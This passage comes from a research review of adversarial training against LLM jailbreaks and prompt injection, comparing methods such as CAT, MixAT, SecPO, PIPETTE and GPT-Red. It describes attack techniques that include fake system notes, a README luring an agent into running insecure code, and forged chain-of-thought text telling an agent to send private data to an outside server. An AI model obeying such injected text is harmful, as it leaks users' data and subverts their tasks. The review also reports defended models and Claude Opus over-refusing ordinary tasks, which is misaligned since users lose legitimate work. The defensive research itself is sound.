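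CAT did better in a retest by Fu and Wang (2026), *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, which trained six models and attacked each with six methods. PAIR's average success rate fell on all six models, for example from 46.2% to 15.2% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 56.0% to 12.2% on Mistral. But the models also became less useful. Before training, a judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time, and afterwards only 16% of the time. Vicuna fell from 77% to 37%, and Qwen, which lost least, from 91% to 77%. Some of the apparent robustness may come from the models giving worse answers in general.

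### Adding paraphrases

If embedding attacks don't cover rewording, developers can add reworded requests to the training data. Dékány and colleagues do this in a method they call MixAT. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, which costs less than a dollar for the whole training run. The embedding attack then starts from the rewritten request instead of the original, so the set of possible attacks becomes

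$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains the paraphrases of $x$. Half of the training batches use paraphrases and the other half use the original requests.

The table shows the share of requests that at least one attack broke.

| Model | No defence | Embedding attacks only (CAT) | Paraphrases only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
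| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Each kind of training protected against attacks that the other did not. Models trained only on paraphrases resisted other paraphrases fairly well, except for the largest model, but GCG still succeeded on more than half of the requests. The results also depended on how the two kinds of training were combined. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr on paraphrases and embedding attacks in separate batches, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 15% for MixAT.

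Generating new attacks during training also mattered. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated every training attack in advance against the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded against Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. This supports the idea that defenders benefit from being able to repeat the search throughout training, not just from having a large stock of old attacks.

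Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, because MixAT ran for fewer training steps. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples lowered the share of requests for which an attack succeeded from 15% to 7.5%, but raised the cost to about $80 on the same hardware. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from embedding attacks and paraphrases, at a much lower cost than with GCG attacks added.

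MixAT models still refuse too often. They answered between 40% and 74% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process, while the undefended models answered at least 98%. The tests also relied on existing attack methods. These optimise their prompts against the defended model, but an attack designed around MixAT's weaknesses might succeed more often.

### Attacks inside the model

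Latent adversarial training attacks a model's hidden states instead of its embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, such as the meaning of a request. One attack there might stand in for many wordings.

Their method uses PGD to change the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each layer. The attack pushes the model towards a harmful reply, and training teaches it to refuse anyway. The attack changes only the positions that belong to the user's prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding attacks and tested the result on Llama 3 8B:

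| Attack | Original model | Refusal training without attacks | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training produced most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling, unlike in the Gemma experiment, where training without attacks barely helped. Against PAIR, only the version trained with attacks improved on the original model. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with almost all harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test Llama 3 with embedding attacks alone, so the table doesn't show how much the deeper attacks contributed. They also found some working jailbreaks by hand.

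Other researchers have struggled to reproduce these results. When Dékány and colleagues attacked the released Llama 3 model, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, far below CAT's 82.5%. The figure was 67.5% for a model they trained with the published code. On Zephyr, one version of the method left 97.5% of requests vulnerable, and another left 52.5% vulnerable but lowered the model's MMLU score to 22.9%, about what guessing would give.

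In July 2026, He, Lin and colleagues reduced the computation further in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. To reduce this, they search for attacks on a smaller copy of the model, which omits the 25% of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, and then apply those attacks to the full model. They also freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to the hidden states of the last few tokens, which has about 0.01% as many parameters.

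They tested language models that classify text rather than generate it. The table shows GCG's success rate against models that judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Attacks used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GCG text attacks (R2D2) | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Latent attacks | 2% | 10% | 14% |
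| Latent attacks, cheaper method | 15% | 26% | 33% |

Training with the smaller copy used 29.6% less computation per step than ordinary latent training, but produced less robust models. The copy also has to stay close to the original. On Pythia, removing 25% of those neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, and removing half raised it to 89%.

The other rows are more relevant to whether protection carries over to text attacks. Training on latent attacks protected all three classifiers against GCG better than training on GCG (R2D2) did, and used 5 to 22 times less computation per step. He and colleagues acknowledge that R2D2 might catch up with more training. The tests also covered only classifiers, which have a much simpler job than chatbots, and included no rewording attacks like PAIR.

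### Why robustness might carry over

Training on vectors that no text can produce doesn't obviously help against text. Fu and Wang proved a version of carry-over for a simplified model, a transformer without its non-linear parts. The model reads $N$ worked examples of a linear rule, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and predicts the answer for a new input. A matrix $W$ turns each input into an embedding. During training, the attacker moves each embedding $Wx_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. In the test, the attacker can't touch the embeddings and instead moves the last $M$ inputs by up to $\rho$, much as a jailbreak adds a suffix to a prompt. The model's expected error under this attack is at most

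$$O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, training with a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the limit on the error in the test because it makes the model less sensitive to any change in the embeddings. An embedding is the input multiplied by $W$, so the model also becomes less sensitive to changes in the input.

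This is a reason to expect some carry-over, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error itself may not fall when the bound does. The singular values come from the trained model, so they may change with $\varepsilon$. There may also be a trade-off. In the formula for the trained model, if $\varepsilon$ grows while $W$ stays fixed, the prediction shrinks towards zero for every input. An attacker can't change such a prediction, but it is useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything.

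Fu and Wang used the theorem to design a new term for CAT that keeps the singular values close together. The results were mixed. Vicuna's answers won 65% of comparisons, up from 37%, but the model became slightly less robust. Llama 3.1's answers won only 30%, down from 46%. The results are also hard to interpret because the new version cut the weight of the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could have made Vicuna more useful. Varying the strength of the new term between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which is surprising if the term was responsible.

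An earlier result from the same line of theory concerns carry-over between text attacks. Longer GCG suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take more time and memory to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, proved a bound for a similar simplified model that depends on

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

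Here the developer trains on suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$, and the attacker later uses suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the developer only needs to double the training length to keep the ratio the same. Experiments on five language models showed the same pattern. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. This favours defenders, who can train on short attacks and still gain protection against long ones. But the test attacks also added suffixes, so the result doesn't show that training on suffixes, or on embeddings, protects against rewording.

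### A test on prompt injection

The clearest negative result comes from the SecPO paper of October 2026, in which Chen and colleagues trained models to resist prompt injection. They first tried embedding attacks on Llama 3.1 8B because they wanted an inner loop that used less compute. Even the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about a minute of GPU time per example, or roughly 320 hours for their 19,157 examples. They eventually settled on a text search.

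The attack added ten vectors in or after the text of each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". It then adjusted these vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection. The model learned from the attacked example through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained it to prefer the reply to the user's request over the reply to the injected request.

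The table compares the results with ordinary training on static injections. The attack success rate comes from SEP, a benchmark that hides an extra instruction in the text the model has to process. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | Steps | SEP attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Static text injections | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at random places | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
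| Vectors at random places | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

More search steps made the model more robust in all three positions but less capable. When the vectors were placed between sentences, going from five steps to ten cut the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the MMLU-Pro score fell from 45.2% to 25.9% and the share of school mathematics problems solved fell from 83.0% to 69.7%. None of the six versions did better than static training, which needs no search.

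### Why the findings differ

The jailbreak and prompt injection experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | CAT | Embedding test on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Refuse the harmful request | Do the user's task and ignore the injected instruction |
| What the attack changes | The embedding of every token in the request | Ten extra vectors |
| Limit on each change | A fixed distance | None described |
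| Ordinary training data | Seven examples per harmful one, none in CAPO | None described |
| Comparison | The original model | A model trained on static injections |
| Attacks in the test | GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, run against each model | Six fixed templates |

The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. Static training already stopped 98.2% of the static attacks, which left almost no room for improvement, but when Chen and colleagues used an adaptive search, the same model failed in 89.1% of cases. Training on adaptive text attacks with DPO cut that rate to 29.2%, even though it did slightly worse than static training on the static test, with an attack success rate of 2.3%. Embedding training might have a similar benefit that static tests don't show, but Chen and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on those six models.

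That wouldn't explain the loss of capability. The size of the changes may have caused it. CAT limits how far the vectors can move, so extra steps search the same small region more thoroughly. Without a fixed limit, ten steps can move them roughly twice as far as five, so the model may have trained on inputs too strange to be useful. The lack of ordinary training data could also have contributed, although CAPO had none either and its models lost much less capability. Nobody has repeated the prompt injection test with a limit on distance or with ordinary data added.

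The loss function may also explain the embedding experiments' poor results. DPO compares the model being trained with its undefended version, and Chen and colleagues argue that this limits security when the undefended version's input also contains the injection. Their SecPO loss uses the clean text as that input instead. CAPO similarly leaves the embedding attack out of the original model's input. Chen and colleagues ran all six embedding experiments with DPO, so it is unknown whether the experiments would have worked with SecPO.

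Whether protection carries over to text attacks may also depend on the task. A chatbot can resist a jailbreak by refusing whenever an input looks suspicious, and CAT models do refuse many harmless requests. Refusing doesn't help against prompt injection, because the model still has to complete the user's task. But refusal can't fully explain why protection carries over. The film-review classifiers of He and colleagues couldn't refuse, yet those trained on embedding or latent attacks resisted GCG and still classified at least 94% of ordinary reviews correctly.

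Finally, the ten vectors left the wording of each injection unchanged. Adaptive attackers mostly reword their injections, and CAT has been least reliable against reworded jailbreaks. MixAT greatly reduced that weakness by starting its embedding attacks from paraphrases. The same approach might work for prompt injection, but none of these experiments tested it.

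## Does more automated red-teaming find new weaknesses or the same ones again?

Text attacks take more computation to find than embedding attacks, so a developer who trains on them needs the model to learn something from each one. Making the search more efficient keeps helping if every new attack exposes a new weakness, because the developer can fix one weakness, search again and find another. It helps less if the search keeps finding the same trick in different words, since most of the additional attacks are then duplicates.

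Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses, and $p_i$ is the chance that a successful attack exploits weakness $i$. After $n$ successful attacks, the developer can expect to have seen

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]$$

of them at least once. If all 20 are equally likely, 100 attacks reveal almost all of them. If one trick accounts for 99% of successes and the other 19 weaknesses share the remaining 1%, 100 attacks reveal about two weaknesses, 1,000 reveal about nine, and it takes around 10,000 to reveal nearly all. More search still helps in the second case, but the developer needs about 100 times as much of it.

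Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to find the same weaknesses again, because each success makes them more likely to reuse the trick that worked. OpenAI noted that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) was OpenAI's early attempt to generate attacks that were both varied and effective.

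### A separate search for every training example

Chen and colleagues turned to a text search based on PAIR after embedding attacks failed to protect against prompt injection. Each search starts with an ordinary task, such as finding the prime numbers between 4 and 20, with an unrelated instruction hidden in the text the model has to process. The search repeats PAIR's cycle for 30 rounds and tries eight new versions of the injection in each. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 10 for how fully it follows the injection and suggests improvements, and the program keeps the best version for the next round.

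The best of the 240 attempts becomes the training example. In the prime number case, the search produced a fake system note that required the answer to end with a "validation step" of making an anagram of "fire".

The model's weights change after every batch, so later searches attack a more robust model than earlier ones. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU hours, not counting the attacking and judging models, which Chen and colleagues paid to use through Google's online service.

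They also replaced the DPO loss with SecPO. Both have the same form:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right]\right)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $y_w$ is a good reply that does the user's task, and $y_l$ is a bad reply that follows the injection. The input with the injection is $x_{\text{inj}}$, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO also uses $x_{\text{inj}}$ as $x_{\text{ref}}$, while SecPO uses the clean input, because an ideal model would respond to the injected input exactly as the original model responds to the clean one.

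Suppose the original model favours the good reply by 100 to 1 on clean text, but favours the bad reply by 100 to 1 once an injection is added. To reach the same loss, the trained model's odds of giving the good reply must be 10,000 times as high under SecPO as under DPO. If an injection hardly affects the original model, the two losses are almost the same. SecPO therefore puts more weight on the injections that work.

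### Separating the attacks from the loss

Chen and colleagues saved the attacks from the Llama run and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, without searching for new ones. This took seven hours on eight H200s (56 GPU hours). The table shows attack success rates on the SEP benchmark. For each model, the first results column shows MetaSecAlign, the earlier defence that trains on static injections with DPO.

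| Attack used in the test | Llama 8B: static attacks, DPO | Llama 8B: searched attacks, DPO | Llama 8B: searched attacks, SecPO | Qwen 27B: static attacks, DPO | Qwen 27B: saved attacks, DPO | Qwen 27B: saved attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (800 attempts) | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP (800 attempts) | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
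| PISmith (10 attempts) | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Average | 89.6% | 28.2% | 10.5% | 92.6% | 38.0% | 9.2% |

Genetic and TAP use language models to rewrite promising injections. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defence, which is why it needs so few attempts in the test itself.

On Llama, the searched attacks cut the average success rate by a factor of about 3.2, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.7. On Qwen, attacks saved from another model's training cut the rate by a factor of 2.4, and the loss cut it by a factor of 4.1. The saved attacks were thus still useful but seem to have helped less than fresh ones, as Dékány and colleagues also found for jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than size. It also includes no model trained with the new loss on static attacks, so it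 can't show how much the loss would achieve alone.

The saved attacks also improved a different training method, SecOPD, which teaches a model to imitate its own behaviour on clean text. Chen and colleagues replaced SecOPD's static injections with the saved attacks and kept everything else the same. The success rate of the Genetic attack on Qwen fell from 86.7% to 34.4%.

The protection extended well beyond the training data, which contained no agent tasks. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 fixed injections in realistic agent tasks, MetaSecAlign's version of Qwen failed 45.9% of the time and SecPO's version 7.6%. The SecPO model also resisted instructions written on images, although it had trained only on text. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts succeeded against MetaSecAlign 77% to 100% of the time, depending on which of three goals it pursued, but never succeeded against the SecPO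 model. These results would be unlikely if the model had only memorised the wording of the training attacks.

Still, the training and test attacks have a lot in common. TAP is closely related to PAIR, and all three adaptive text attacks use language models to write persuasive instructions. Chen and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's README file contained the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran code with a weak security function. The fake validation step in the training example uses much the same trick, so the model may have been trained on this technique many times without learning to resist every version of it.

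The experiment also doesn't show how much of the search was necessary. Chen and colleagues did not systematically vary settings such as the number of attempts, because adaptive tests cost too much. Perhaps 24 attempts per example would have worked nearly as well as 240.

### When a larger collection gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the tool that finds more attacks also gives the better defence. It compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents do things like shopping and managing code on GitHub. PISmith's attacks succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer's succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

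The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using TAP, Genetic and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. In the worst of the three tests, attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

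That is 19 tasks against 11. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives about an 11% chance of a gap at least this large if the two collections were equally good. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but the difference was only one or two tasks in every setup except the first. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes the test as small and tough. The researchers picked the 40 tasks because static attacks already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on ordinary tasks.

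The result concerns the number of successful attacks rather than the amount of search. RL-Hammer tried 128 injections in each of 250 training steps, or 32,000 in total, while PISmith tried 64 per step, or 16,000. PISmith collected more successful attacks because a larger share of its attempts worked, but RL-Hammer, which searched twice as much, gave the better defence in this setup.

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques, a problem called mode collapse. Once an attacker learns, for example, that telling the agent its task is already finished often works, it can earn a high reward by repeating that claim everywhere. Both tools are designed to prevent this, but they measure variety in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's attacker could meet its variety target by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but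 reduces that reward once its attacks start to succeed.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built in response, rewards an attacker for finding a new technique. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program turns these descriptions into vectors and looks for 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce them. One technique is to declare the current task complete and then give new instructions. Another is to disguise the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list.

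A second language model then grades how fully the known techniques explain each new injection, on a scale that the program converts to a score $E$ between 0 and 1. The attacker earns its usual reward for success plus an extra reward based on

$$r_{\text{new}}=S\,(1-E),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that merely rewords a known technique has $E$ close to 1 and earns almost nothing extra. A strange attack that fails also earns nothing extra. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops earning the bonus and the attacker has to look for another.

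He and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each tool's collection explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the tools had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two updates. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. The grading model's scores may be unreliable, since nobody has compared them with human judgements.

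For each training collection, the table shows the highest attack success rate across the three tests after training. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for doing the user's task without obeying the injection. In supervised training, it copies what the original model did when there was no injection.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B: attacks collected** | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
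| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected** | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in every setup, but it was also the largest, and the tools sampled their attacks differently, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The table does show that the number of attacks is a poor guide to their value, because PISmith collected more than RL-Hammer and usually gave a worse defence. Zorz suggests asking the same question of companies that advertise tests against thousands of successful attacks, since many of those may be the same attack.

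Chen and colleagues' large search may also have worked partly because it was less prone to mode collapse. PAIR's attacking model doesn't learn between searches, so a success on one training example doesn't make it more likely to use the same trick on the next. Their search also made about 4.6 million attempts, compared with tens of thousands in the PIPETTE experiments. He and colleagues had considered such searches too expensive for building a training set.

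The complete PIPETTE system adds its own way of training the defender. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the Genetic attack succeeded on 70% of the 40 tasks before this training and 5% after it, compared with 30% for SecOPD. Across three models trained this way, adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of tasks. The attackers were fairly weak, though, with about 250 attempts per task and an attacking model of only 4 billion weights. Genetic succeeded against the undefended Llama on only 17.5% of tasks, whereas it succeeded every time in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used other tasks and allowed 800 attempts.

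PIPETTE also searches only once, against the undefended model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear during training. A second round might be hard to start, because a new attacker would have few successes to learn from if even 250 adaptive attempts rarely succeed against the trained model.

### Training against several defenders

OpenAI avoids that problem with GPT-Red by training the attacker and the defenders together, an approach called self-play. OpenAI says each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result. Like OpenAI's earlier attacker for its browser agent, GPT-Red can test and revise drafts of its attack before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if that version achieves the attacker's goal within the rules, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and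 finishes the user's task. Training then updates the weights of both.

Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that were very robust to particular kinds of attack. An attack that works on one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it probes each defender for its own weaknesses.

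In one test, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine models whose weights stayed fixed. OpenAI then took the attacks that had worked on each model and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had found different weaknesses in different models. This evidence of variety is indirect, and OpenAI otherwise judged variety mainly by reading the attacks.

Other experiments support continued search. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker trained alongside them. Attackers with fixed weights were less useful for training, even when they could test drafts on the defender. During self-play, the attack success rate repeatedly rose as the attacker found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were generally better against every earlier version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't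 merely forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

At least one of GPT-Red's techniques was new when it appeared. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. GPT-Red wrote search results that imitated this reasoning and included an invented policy requiring the target agent to send private data to an outside server. The agent treated the text as its own earlier reasoning and followed the policy. Attacks of this kind appeared late in training, after simpler ones had become less effective. Another research group discovered the technique independently at about the same time, so people could find it too.

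GPT-Red was made by further training GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's repeat of the 2025 contest, where GPT-Red did far better than people, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attacks with a single draft. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore came from access to the target. The extra training seems to have mattered most on hard cases. In ten data theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

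Smaller projects have had mixed results. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn to deal with jailbreaks. The attacker's reward is higher if an attack works on several models and lower if it resembles earlier successes. For a defender with 14 billion weights, the attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. The test prompts were fixed, however, and the attacker might still be able to avoid the similarity penalty by rewording a familiar technique, because the penalty compares words and sentence meanings. Chen and colleagues point to a less successful project, ARLAS, which trained an agent against a learning attacker but made it only about 1% more secure against static attacks.

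### How independent the GPT-5.6 tests were

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red for most of the tests. The table shows where the attacks in each test came from. Direct prompt injections are user messages meant to override the developer's instructions.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and scenarios left out of training | Mainly GPT-Red, fixed in advance | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the category |
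| Repeat of the 2025 contest | GPT-Red, adapting to the model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | GPT-Red | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Broad set of direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People, fixed in advance | None succeeded |
| Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection | People, fixed in advance | More robust than GPT-5.1 |

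The improvement on fake chain-of-thought attacks shows that a developer can largely fix a weakness after an automated attacker finds it. It is weaker evidence about weaknesses that GPT-Red never found. The contest attacks and Tensor Trust provide some independent evidence, but people wrote both sets against earlier models. Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks have often broken defences that did well against static ones, and GPT-Red is the only adaptive attacker in these results.

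GPT-Red had also finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It could revise its draft attacks on the new model, but its weights did not adapt to that model. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that span several messages.

Outside researchers can't repeat the tests, because OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it. Chen and colleagues would like developers to go further and train their public models to refuse to write prompt injections, so that defenders have better attack tools than anyone else. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models already refused such requests, but the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 did not.

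### What training on text attacks does to ordinary performance

An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious would resist most prompt injections, so a low attack success rate can be misleading. The PIPETTE experiments show how misleading it can be. The table gives the share of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks that each model completed with no attack.

| Attacks used in training | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, supervised | Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised |
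|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 61.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| PISmith | 60.8% | 53.6% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | 59.8% | 58.8% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

Supervised training gave the lowest attack success rates but usually did the most damage to ordinary performance. Training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's task completion rate from 40.2% to 15.5%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from doing less of everything. Training on PIPETTE's more varied attacks did less damage in three of the four setups, perhaps because the model could not simply learn to stop when it saw a few suspicious phrases.

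Reinforcement learning has a related problem. The model gets one reward for the whole task, and that reward is zero whether the agent obeyed the injection or simply gave up. The training signal doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. PIPETTE therefore adds a reward for each token $y_j$ the model writes:

$$r(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid \text{context, hint to ignore the injection})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid \text{context, hint to obey the injection})}.$$

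The program calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same token after each of two hints. Both hints quote the injection, but the first includes an instruction to ignore it and the second an instruction to obey it. The reward is positive if the token is more likely after the first hint. This is possible only in training, when the developer knows exactly where the injection is. PIPETTE also trains the model to check whether each planned action serves the user's request.

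With all these changes, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before training, and Llama also improved slightly. The share of tasks completed by the larger Qwen3.6-27B fell from 93.8% to 92.8%, while SecOPD lowered it to 84.5%.

SecPO had little effect on ordinary performance. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 47.5% after training, although its score on school mathematics fell from 82.9% to 81.3%. The good replies in SecPO's training data come from the original model's responses to clean text, which probably helps preserve its abilities. Tan and colleagues discourage unnecessary refusals by scoring an unsafe answer −1, a plain refusal 0, and a safe and helpful answer 1. Their defenders kept roughly the same scores on tests of reasoning and programming. OpenAI likewise reports that training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected.

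Chen and colleagues found that refusals remain a problem in some leading commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 completed 42 of AgentDyn's 60 ordinary tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 50, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 without any defence. The researchers attribute much of Opus's low score to excessive refusals.

Leading models also differ in how well they resist attacks. On DTaP-Bench, injections succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% against the SecPO version of Qwen. Each model ran inside different agent software, which can affect the result as much as the model does. In the adaptive test on AgentDojo, which allowed 800 attempts per task, the SecPO model was about as secure as GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 is far larger and has several other defences.

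## How attack cost rises when defenders spend more

When both sides can run ten times as much search, the defender gains only if the extra training makes attacks require more than ten times as much search. That requires a scaling slope above 1, and the few slopes measured directly have been below 1. Research on other kinds of conflict suggests that the slope may change as spending grows.

### Why attackers may gain first and defenders later

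Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment by the same proportion. In one of their examples, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because an invader can go around it, so doubling the budget to finish the wall much more than doubles its value.

They found a similar pattern in a simple model of software security. A program has $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds and patches $D$. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not is

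$$\mathbb{E}[S]=A\cdot\frac{N-D}{N}\qquad\text{for } A,D\le N.$$

With 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9.9 usable ones. If each side finds 100, the attacker can expect 90, and if each side finds all 1,000, the attacker has none. When both sides search equally, more searching helps the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

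If the defender has patched $D$ of $N$ flaws, the attacker has to find $N/(N-D)$ flaws to expect one that is still usable. That is two flaws when half are patched, ten when 90% are patched, and 100 when 99% are patched. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this number against $D$ is $D/(N-D)$, which is below 1 until the defender has patched half the flaws and above 1 afterwards. A slope below 1 at today's level of spending therefore doesn't rule out a higher one later.

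Defenders do better in this model if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might increase this overlap. If so, an automated red-teamer that keeps finding the same few tricks is less of a problem when attackers use the same tool, but it still leaves the AI system exposed to attackers who search differently.

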